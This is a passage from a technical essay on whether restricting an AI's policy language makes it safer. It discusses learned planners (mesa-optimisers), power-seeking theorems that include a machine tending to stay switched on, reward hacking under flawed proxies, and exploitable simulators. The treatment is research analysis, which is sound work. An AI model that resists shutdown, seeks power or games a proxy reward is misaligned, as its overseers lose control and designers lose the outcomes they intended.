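Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². With two situations, the best choice is x = 1, which puts 99 of the 100 units into reactions. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which puts the whole budget into the planner and gives each situation 10 units instead of the 5 that reactions alone would give. The model assumes that a planner takes roughly the same number of units to build in any environment. This is doubtful, because practical search methods rely heavily on knowledge of the particular problem. If the model is even roughly right, a language that cannot express planners reduces performance most in varied environments, where an unrestricted search is also most likely to return a planner.

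In 2019 mesa-optimisers were still theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues thought they would mostly appear in systems more advanced than those of the time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report finding one in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from reward alone, with no built-in planner. Taufeeque and colleagues found parts of its memory that record, for each square, which way a box will move when it gets there. Learned connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, so another path can replace it.

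To test whether the network uses these plans, the researchers repeatedly wiped the 59 memory channels that store paths, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. The share fell by 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they wiped 37 randomly chosen path channels. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks.

The network's internal scoring also differs from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a stored path does not reflect its length. Short paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this mismatch harmless and conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Whether the network meets the original definition of a mesa-optimiser is debatable, because its objective is spread across many connections, unlike the single goal test in breadth-first search. But it does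 plan, and it has the memory and repeated computation that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour planning.

A network without such memory can also plan, but its depth limits how far ahead it can search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that searches 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead with k layers, or 5 steps with 5 layers and 33 steps with 8. The paper also proves that training on suitable worked examples can produce this network. A limit on computation may therefore shorten a system's plans without preventing it from planning.

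### Retargetable decision rules

Changing one line gives the maze program a new goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, study this kind of flexibility in general. Each of their decision rules takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. A rule can be a whole training process, so the policy it produces need not contain a goal.

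A rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if one fixed rearrangement of the settings, such as swapping the rewards for two outcomes, turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. The main example uses Pac-Man, a character in a maze video game. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Here A contains only death, B contains the two fruits, and the rule picks the outcome with the highest value. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so Pac-Man survives in the other four.

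The general proof follows the same pattern. If an assignment makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each assignment that favours death has two partners that favour survival, and no two of these assignments share a partner. If a rule has n such swaps with distinct results, at least n times as many rearranged settings favour B as favour A. The rule does not have to maximise anything. For example, picking among the three outcomes at random leads to survival two times in three, whatever their values. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule that always chooses the ghost "stubborn", and such a rule is not retargetable.

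Turner and Tadepalli describe staying alive as seeking power because it keeps more outcomes available. The same applies to a machine that its owners might switch off. If switching it off leaves one outcome and leaving it on allows a thousand, most ways of rearranging a given reward among those outcomes favour staying on.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular agent will resist being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking systems, and are no cause for concern if the system shares human interests or its decision rule is not retargetable. They are also less worried about rules that can be retargeted only between immediate actions. Suppose only one of a player's five possible actions avoids death. A rule that looks only at each action's own reward will pick one of the other four under most rewards, and the player will die.

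Counting the possible rewards that favour an outcome also doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection to an earlier theorem that Turner and Tadepalli generalise. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of a decent person's values favour a crime, but this does not make decent people likely to commit one. In a second example, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there. The reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off does not rely on the count.

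*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney finds some truth in it, but proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and a Karel robot is not in that situation.

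Thorstad's reply relies partly on agents being able to learn values from reasonably good training, but a search over small programs learns no values beyond the score it receives. On the other hand, designers write that score for a purpose rather than drawing it at random from all possible rearrangements, so how much the count matters depends on the mistakes they tend to make.

A restricted language makes the whole process less retargetable when no permitted program can reach the alternative outcomes. Suppose a search always returns the best permitted program for Pac-Man. The effect of a restriction depends on which outcomes it removes:

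| Outcomes that permitted programs can reach | Value assignments, out of six, under which Pac-Man survives |
|---|---|
| Death, cherry, apple | 4 |
| Death, cherry | 3 |
| Death only | 0 |
| Cherry, apple | 6 |

The last row complicates any safety argument based on restricting the language. If a language has no way to stop a machine, every program written in it keeps the machine running, whatever the reward. A restriction makes power-seeking less likely only if it removes the ways of gaining power and keeps the ways of giving it up.

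Missing sensors can also prevent retargeting. The robot that starts in a random corner has no compass, so moving a reward from one corner to another doesn't change any program's average score. No reward can therefore make the search return a program that goes to the north-east corner more often than the others.

A weak search can have a similar but less dependable effect. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items elsewhere cannot retarget it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed to explore, can reach much more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable.

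Excluding internal planners is a weaker restriction than excluding outcomes. A finished decision tree can't be retargeted because it has no goal test to edit, but a designer can still retarget the training process by changing the reward and searching for a new tree.

### A table that imitates a planner

A policy written in a language without loops or storage can still produce behaviour that looks planned. If we run breadth-first search from every square of a maze and record the first action each time, the resulting table will guide the robot along the same routes as the search. The table needs one entry for every combination of square and direction, but no goal test or model.

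Size limits this trick. For one 20×20 maze and one goal, 1,600 entries are enough. Covering every possible goal in an open maze takes 640,000, which a computer can still store easily. Covering every possible arrangement of walls takes more than 10¹²⁰, while the Python program handles them all in a few dozen lines. So in practice, excluding planners rules out planned behaviour across a wide variety of mazes, but not in a few familiar ones.

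A table that covers many goals also contains information about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices when it is given different goals, so it applies whether a planner or a table produces those choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments with chance and hidden information, and reports that the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps of reasoning the goals require. This is consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' claim that a table is never an optimiser, because the 640,000 entries contain enough information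 to reconstruct the maze but the table does not use it to search.

In the original maze, a table copied from a planner that was heading for the stairs will take the robot to the stairs every time. If somebody then blocks a doorway, breadth-first search on the updated map finds another route, but the table keeps sending the robot into the new wall.

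## When a smaller set of policies makes a flawed reward safe

Deleting putMarker from the Karel grammar made a faulty cleaning score harmless, because the remaining programs could raise the score only by removing markers. Skalse and colleagues worked out, in general, when a smaller set of policies makes a flawed reward safe. Their results are discouraging for policies that choose actions with adjustable probabilities and more hopeful for deterministic programs, although the results for deterministic programs guarantee a designer less than they first seem to.

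### Hackability

Write J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) for the values of a policy π under the true reward and the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable on a policy set if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score but makes the outcome worse for the designer. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score when the designer prefers one of them.

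Two rewards are unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A missing sensor can produce either case, as it did when Karel had no sensor to distinguish red markers from blue. The more interesting question is whether a proxy can leave out part of what the designer wants and still be unhackable.

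The definition covers every pair of policies in the set, however bad, because Skalse and colleagues did not want to assume anything about the route training takes or where it stops. Two rewards that are unhackable therefore stay unhackable when policies are removed from the set, but adding a single policy can make them hackable.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each policy can be written as three digits, one for each room in that order, so 101 means cleaning the attic and the kitchen. A reward assigns points to each room, and a policy's value is the total for the rooms it cleans.

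Let the true reward be [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 0, 0], which rewards only the attic, is hackable because policy 100 beats 011 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses 1 to 2 on the true reward. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable because a policy that scores higher on it leads by at least 1, and the kitchen, which the proxy leaves out, can at most reduce that lead to a tie on the true reward.

The effect of rounding off details is just as hard to predict. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for every room is unhackable. If the true reward for the kitchen is 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, while their true reward is only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues found no simpler way to tell which omissions are safe than checking every pair of policies.

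Now suppose the robot's language has a single template, "clean the first k rooms", with the rooms always in the same order. It permits only the policies 000, 100, 110 and 111. This excludes 011, so the proxy [1, 0, 0] is now unhackable. Any two rewards are unhackable on these four policies if neither gives a room negative points. A policy with a larger k cleans every room that one with a smaller k cleans, so its value cannot be lower under either reward.

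For rewards like these, the template doesn't lower the best achievable true reward, since 111 is the best of all eight policies. But optimizing an unhackable proxy can still produce a poor policy. The proxy [1, 0, 0] gives 100, 110 and 111 the same score, so a search may return 100 and miss two thirds of the available true reward.

Then somebody leaves a half-finished jigsaw on the bedroom floor. Cleaning the bedroom now does 2 points of damage, so the true reward is [1, −2, 1]. The proxy, however, rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

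| Program | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | True reward [1, −2, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 111 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With the jigsaw there, 110 scores higher than 100 on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A search guided by the proxy returns 110 or 111, and the designer would do at least as well with a robot that cleaned nothing. The template was safe only on the assumption that cleaning never does harm. Even a small harm makes reversals possible, though on a smaller scale. If cleaning a room is worth 0.3 points but uses 0.5 points' worth of electricity, that room's true reward is −0.2.

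A designer who knows about the jigsaw can drop the bedroom from the template. The remaining programs clean nothing, the attic, or the attic and kitchen. Their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 1 and their true values are 0, 1 and 2, so the rewards are unhackable again. Deleting putMarker worked the same way. In both cases the designer knew which behaviour was harmful and designed the language to exclude it. Making the language small without that knowledge does not give the same protection.

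### Value is linear in visit counts

To see how far these examples generalise, it helps to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The visit count F(s, a) is the average number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, just as later rewards do. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of its visit counts, with the rewards as weights:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a).

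Skalse and colleagues analyse the earlier environment with two rooms and two buttons, where each button leads to the room with the same letter. They use a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose the true reward in room A is 0 for pressing A and 3 for pressing B, and in room B it is 2 for pressing A and 1.2 for pressing B.

| Policy | A in room A | B in room A | A in room B | B in room B | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
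| Always A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in the same room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Switch rooms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that always presses A starts in room A half the time and is there at every later step, so the first entry is ½ + (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1.5.

Policies may also choose their actions at random. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, picture the visit counts of all policies as a shape with flat faces and a deterministic policy at each corner. For the two rooms, this shape is a flat four-sided figure. Under each reward, value rises fastest in one direction across the figure and stays constant along lines at right angles to that direction. Two rewards with the same direction are equivalent, even if value rises more steeply under one. Some rankings match no direction, and Skalse and colleagues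 found that only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of the four deterministic policies come from any reward.

Their first theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning it includes a policy that stays in the set when all its action probabilities change slightly and independently in every state. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

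The four-sided figure shows the idea of the proof. The slight changes in probability trace out a small disc of visit counts. If two rewards slope in different directions, some step inside the disc raises the value of one and lowers the value of the other, so the rewards are hackable. Two unhackable, non-trivial rewards must therefore slope in the same direction on the disc. Because value is linear in visit counts, each reward's slope is the same everywhere, so the two rewards agree about every comparison in the set, including comparisons between policies far from the disc. The same argument works for larger environments, which need more dimensions.

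The disc can be as small as we like, so the theorem covers some sets that sound safe, such as all policies whose value is within some margin of the best, or all policies that take one favoured action at least 99% of the time in every state. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers have to limit the set of policies, limit how hard they optimise, or not optimise a reward at all.

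### A safe proxy for every finite set

Their second theorem shows why limiting the set of policies might work. With an exception described below, for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite, which reverses the ranking of every pair of policies. A pair's ranking cannot reverse without passing through a tie. At the first tie, at least one pair that the true reward ranks has become equal, but no pair has reversed, so the reward at that point is the required proxy. The rest of the proof shows that the gradual change can avoid trivial rewards.

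We can see this in the two-room example by lowering the last reward from 1.2. At 1.1, the four policies keep the same order. At 1, "always A" and "stay" tie with a value of 1. At 0.8, "stay" falls below "always A". Lowering the last reward to 1 therefore gives an unhackable proxy for the original, while lowering it to 0.8 gives a hackable one.

This guarantee fails if the agent can choose between policies by flipping a weighted coin. Suppose an agent flips one at the start of each run, switches rooms throughout 1 run in 100, and always presses A in the other 99. It averages 1.04 under both the true reward and the proxy with 1 in the last place. The policy "stay" gets 1.2 from the true reward and 1 from the proxy, so the coin-flipping agent scores higher than "stay" on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

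The exception became known in May 2026, when *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the theorem. The original version required only two policies with different visit counts, which is not enough. If the set contains just "stay" and "switch", every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other. A second non-trivial reward is equivalent to the first if it ranks them in the same order, and hackable if it reverses the order. The same happens with more policies if all their visit counts lie on a single line, because any reward must rise along the line, fall along it or stay flat. The corrected theorem excludes these cases. The paper calls the oversight minor, and it should rarely matter for a language with more than a handful of programs.

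Two-policy sets also show how little an unhackability guarantee can cover. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that trains a policy on a designer's proxy reward, collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, uses them to learn a correction to the proxy, and repeats. The paper proves that, under strong assumptions including error-free comparisons, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. The repaired reward and the true reward are then unhackable on the set containing only those two policies.

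This is a useful minimum standard, but it covers only two policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training for much longer on a repaired reward eventually made performance worse in a simulation of insulin treatment, but not in their traffic and pandemic simulations.

### Applying the theorems to programs

Neither theorem is stated for programming languages, so applying them to a DSL takes some inference. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, a language with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on program length permits only finitely many deterministic programs. The proof of the second theorem uses only visit counts, so it also covers programs with loops and counters. Some incomplete proxy is therefore unhackable for such a language, unless all the visit counts lie on one line.

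The designer's own proxy may still be hackable, as it is in the jigsaw example, which has only four programs. The proof also doesn't help a designer find a safe proxy, because it starts from the true reward, which the designer has failed to write down. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that the theorem relies on small perturbations of the true reward and calls it "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". The cleaning template's guarantee is more practical because it covers every proxy and every true reward that satisfy a condition the designer may be able to check.

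Small errors in the proxy are less of a worry. If the proxy is wrong by at most ε on each step, its value for each policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so it cannot reverse the order of two policies whose true values differ by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 0.2 points. The values of programs are usually much closer together than this. If only one in a million of Karel's 1.5 × 10¹¹ memoryless policies had distinct values between 0 and 10, the average gap between neighbouring values would be below 0.0001. Some reversals would be hard to avoid, but none would lower the true value of the designer's choice by more than 0.2 points.

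Policies with adjustable probabilities are harder to assess. Suppose a Karel policy has a separate set of five action probabilities for each of the 16 possible observations. Each set must add up to 1, so only four of its probabilities are free, and the policy has 64 free numbers in total. An open set of policies on an 8×8 grid would need four free numbers for each of at least 256 states, or at least 1,024 in total. The policy set is therefore infinite but contains no open set, so neither theorem applies.

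Skalse and colleagues show with a small example that sets like this can go either way. The cleaning robot shows what makes the difference. Let the true reward be [1, 1, 1] and the proxy [1, 0, 0] again, and compare two languages, each with one adjustable probability p:

```
Language 1:  do nothing
          |  clean attic; with probability p: clean bedroom and kitchen

Language 2:  clean attic
          |  with probability p: clean all three rooms
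```

In the first language, the second program scores 1 on the proxy and 1 + 2p on the true reward. Doing nothing scores 0 on both, so the rewards are unhackable. In the second language, setting p to ½ gives an average of ½ on the proxy and 1½ on the true reward, while cleaning only the attic gives 1 on both. Switching from p = ½ to cleaning only the attic therefore raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, so the rewards are hackable, even though the two languages have equally few adjustable numbers.

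The least protective languages let a program choose at random, with any odds, among all the permitted programs at the start of a run. A short argument by Skalse and colleagues about policies that may depend on the past also applies to these languages. Take two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial, and mix a program that is worst on both with one that is best on both. Any third program has the same true value as one such mixture and the same proxy value as one such mixture. If these are different mixtures, the one halfway between them beats the third program on one reward and loses to it on the other. So the two mixtures must be the same for each program, which makes the two rewards equivalent. A designer who wants the grammar to protect against hacking should leave out this kind of random choice, or fix its odds. A program that takes a random action exactly 1% of the time adds no adjustable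 probabilities, so the set of programs stays finite.

### How much a smaller set limits the damage

Restricting the set of policies can also help by limiting the size of the proxy's errors. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) defines a policy's gap as its proxy value minus its true value, and points out that the largest gap in a subset cannot exceed the largest gap in the full set. The two are equal if the subset includes the policy with the largest gap.

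Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs and a family of policies with a single parameter, which shifts probability towards one end of the list or the other. The starting policy has a true value of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Moving the parameter as far as it goes in the direction this proxy rewards raises the true value to 0.60. The restriction protects against the proxy's error because the parameter cannot put all the probability on the worst output. An unrestricted method, which draws thousands of samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, ends up with a true value near 0.10. A second proxy overrates an output that is already common. Moving the same parameter in the direction this proxy rewards lowers the true value to 0.04 while the proxy value rises to 0.87, so the restriction gives almost no protection against this error.

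Staying close to a starting policy gives a firmer limit. If the proxy's errors span a range of width M, then a policy's gap can exceed the starting policy's gap by at most M√(d/2), where d is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.1. Wahi stresses that the limit must be on how much behaviour changes, not on how much text changes. The same caution applies to programs, because adding one "not" to a condition barely changes a program's length but can change every action the robot takes.

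### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a policy with a low score and excellent true value as seriously as one with a high score and poor true value, although the first is much less worrying. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would undervalue that achievement. They suggest two softer definitions, one that ignores small reversals and another that accounts for how likely reversals are to come up in training.

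Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability clearly too restrictive because only a rescaled version of the true reward can satisfy it. This criticism is fair for the set of all policies, but they overlook finite sets. Their alternative starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together in normal traffic. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy does.

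Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true value. The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that any neighbourhood of the base policy still contains reversals for nearly every proxy, but the guarantee ensures that they do not leave the designer worse off than before.

Experiments confirm that many hackable rewards do little damage. Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 tests in small artificial environments. They optimised proxies at various distances from the true reward, steadily increasing the pressure. The policies could use any action probabilities, so nearly all the pairs of proxy and true reward must have been hackable. The true value fell from an earlier peak in only 19.3% of the tests. The rewards were random, so this figure doesn't show how often a designer's mistakes cause trouble.

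Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand for four simulated environments, and five of them led to policies with low true reward. They also varied optimisation power, their term for the effective search space of policies, which depends on network size, training length, and the precision of actions and observations. In a traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed roughly constant. In another version, where the proxy was average speed, small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, while large ones stopped it on the slip road so that motorway traffic didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time, because the stopped car never completed its trip.

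These experiments used neural networks, but they are among the closest tests of whether a smaller set of policies reduces the damage from a flawed reward. The effect depended on the proxy reward. In a flying game where the proxy rewarded surviving with as few shots as possible, larger networks usually earned more true reward as well.

### When the world model is wrong

All of these results assume that policies have the same values during the search as they will have in use. Designers often search for programs in a simulator, which can be wrong even if the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of hackability to this problem. A world model gives the probability of each next state after each action. Two world models are exploitable on a policy set if, under the same reward, some policy π has a higher value than another policy π′ in one model and a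 lower value in the other.

A small language doesn't automatically protect against a flawed reward. Suppose a language permits only two programs for fetching a marker worth 10 points, with a discount factor of 0.9. One program crosses the kitchen and picks up the marker on its third action, for a value of 8.1. The other goes through the hall and picks it up on its fifth, for a value of about 6.6. The simulator leaves out the wet kitchen floor, where the real robot slips and fails half the time. The kitchen program's true value is therefore 4.05, but the search still returns it because its simulated value is higher.

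The paper proves a counterpart of the first theorem for world models. On any policy set that contains an open set, two world models are exploitable unless they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof has to be different because an error in one probability affects where the agent is at every later step, so value is not linear in a model's probabilities.

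The second theorem has no such counterpart, because a finite policy set does not guarantee that there is an imperfect world model that is safe but not equivalent. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another never earns any, and a third always falls in between, whatever the world model. Every world model therefore ranks the three policies identically, so no model can mislead the search, but no imperfect model is safe without being equivalent either. The conditions that would guarantee such a model remain an open question.

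The paper proves a limit on how strongly the simulator and reality can disagree about which of two policies is better. The limit depends on the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001 in total. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps. If one policy scores higher in the simulator and the other scores higher in reality, the two gaps can't both exceed about 0.09 points. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the limit rises to about 9 points out of 100. These limits hold for every policy set, however large. A designer can therefore get this protection without restricting the language, but only by giving little weight to anything that happens much later.

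## Which of the permitted programs the search returns

Many permitted programs can tie for the best score, but a search usually returns only one of them. The factors that determine which one make up the search's inductive bias. The language is one of these factors, because many searches reach short programs first, and a behaviour that takes three lines in one language may take thirty in another.

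### How a built-in function changes the odds

Suppose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and no program is the beginning of a longer one. Suppose also that a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit then halves the weight.

A robot has to find the marker in a maze, and in every training maze the marker is in the exit doorway, so going to the marker and going to the exit earn the same score. In the designer's language, the shortest program that goes to the marker is 6 bits long and has a weight of 1/64, while the shortest one that goes to the exit is 10 bits long and has a weight of 1/1,024. A search that draws programs at random by weight is 16 times as likely to draw the marker program as the exit program, and a search that tries short programs first always reaches the marker program first.

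The designer then adds a built-in function, goTo, which takes the robot to one of four landmarks: the exit, the stairs, the lift or the charging point. Longer programs could already reach all four, so the policy set stays the same. Every program in the new language starts with an extra bit. A 0 means that a program in the old language follows. A 1 means goTo, and two more bits choose the landmark.

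| | Old language | With goTo |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the marker | 6 bits | 7 bits |
| Go to the exit | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| Odds | 16 to 1 for the marker | 16 to 1 for the exit |

The score and the mazes haven't changed, but the search will now probably return a robot that heads for the exit wherever the marker is. If even one training maze had the marker somewhere else, the exit program would score lower than the marker program, however short it was. But designers seldom know which features always occur together in their tests. In the video game Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle tends to follow the ball, so a policy can do well by tracking either.

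### The invariance theorem

A well-known theorem seems to make the choice of language unimportant. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any two languages A and B that can each carry out every possible computation, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The proof is to write an interpreter for B in language A and put it in front of the shortest B program for x. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x.

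A 1,000-bit interpreter adds only 0.1% to the length of a million-bit program. But weights halve with every bit, so 1,000 bits can change the odds between two programs by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In the maze example, goTo made the marker program 1 bit longer and the exit program 7 bits shorter, and this 8-bit swing reversed the odds from 16:1 to 1:16. For policies only a few lines long, the theorem therefore allows almost any order of preference. The theorem doesn't cover Karel, which has no variables and so can't run an interpreter for a general-purpose language.

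*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the same problem in prediction. When a program can generate a sequence, the number of mistakes made by a predictor that weights programs by length has a limit proportional to the length of the shortest such program. If that program is longer than the sequence, the limit guarantees nothing. But the predictor recovers from a bad choice of language if the sequence is long enough.

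### A language that misleads an ideal agent

Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts may never recover from a bad choice of language. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a program can describe, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected return. Its programs describe environments, whereas programs in a policy language describe behaviours, so the result is a warning for designers of policy languages but doesn't prove that the same failure occurs in those languages.

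Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a computer can run, such as turning left forever, and define a trap for it. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap behaves exactly like the usual weighted mixture of all environments. The first time the agent deviates, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. They choose a language in which the trap has such a short program that its weight is ½, while the usual mixture has weight ε/2 for some small number ε.

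If ε = 0.1 and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the trap has 10/11 of the total weight and the usual mixture has 1/11. While the agent keeps turning left, both predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change these weights. If it stops turning left, its expected return is at most 1/11, about 0.09, because the trap would then give a return of zero. As long as the agent expects a return above 0.1 from turning left, it will keep turning left.

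The result can be worse than acting at random. Leike and Hutter describe a game that pays 1 point for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. With a trap built around this policy, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. More generally, for any policy that a computer can run, some choice of language makes AIXI perform almost the same as that policy in every environment.

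A different construction, by Leike and Hutter, leaves the agent with no preference between policies. The agent has two possible actions and cares about only the first m steps. Every environment program starts with m extra bits, one for each of these steps, and each bit determines whether the environment swaps the two actions at that step. Averaged over all settings of these bits, the agent's choices don't change its expected reward, so every policy is optimal.

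Requiring a short translation to and from some sensible language can fail to exclude such languages. For ε = 0.1, the trap language needs at most 4 extra bits to run programs from the sensible one. The translation in the other direction has to describe the policy, so it is also short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the arbitrary choice to which language to call sensible.

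AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. Exploration helps with this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling eventually performs as well as the best policy. In this method, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Exploring can be dangerous outside a simulator, though.

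A search that runs each candidate program in a simulator has an advantage over AIXI because it measures each candidate's score. A bad language then mostly slows the search, though it can also affect which program the search returns when candidates tie or time runs out.

### What a larger grammar does

Researchers in program synthesis have measured how much a larger language slows the search. In one common method, the user supplies a grammar and a specification, which is a logical statement of what the program must do. A learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far. A verifier then either proves that the program meets the specification or returns a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. The counterexample is added to the examples, and a new round begins. A program that fits the examples but violates the specification is called spurious, and each spurious proposal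 adds a round.

*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) tested five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six grammars, each containing the one before. Every problem asked for a loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts, stays true after each pass, and guarantees the desired result at the end. All five tools failed on some problems that they could solve with a smaller grammar. When multiplication by constants was added to the grammar, for example, the tool CVC4 failed to solve 21 such problems within the 30-minute limit.

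One of the problems concerns this loop, where m and n are whole numbers with 0 ≤ m ≤ n:

```
x = 0
y = m
while x < n:
    x = x + 1
    if x > m: y = y + 1
```

The task is to prove that y equals n when the loop ends, which is true because y is always the larger of x and m. Padhi and colleagues measured how long their tool, LoopInvGen, took to find an invariant with each grammar.

| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Seconds |
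|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Tests for equality | Failed | – |
| Intervals | Comparisons such as < and ≥ | 19 | 0.32 |
| Octagons | Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by constants | 57 | 2.48 |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 |
| Peano | Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 |

The tool found the same invariant with Peano as with Polyhedra, and that invariant uses only comparisons, which Intervals already provides. During the search, the Peano grammar also led the tool to try conditions such as x²y > 1, which have nothing to do with how the loop works.

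A larger grammar also slows the search because it contains more programs to try. Padhi and colleagues separated the two effects by counting rounds. When a richer grammar made LoopInvGen slower, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of cases and rose in 27%, so spurious programs contributed to roughly a quarter of the slowdowns.

Their theorems explain why this is hard to avoid. Adding rules to a grammar can never reduce the number of spurious programs for a given set of examples, because the larger grammar still permits all the old ones. If the grammar is large enough, there is also some solvable problem for which any set of m examples leaves at least one spurious program.

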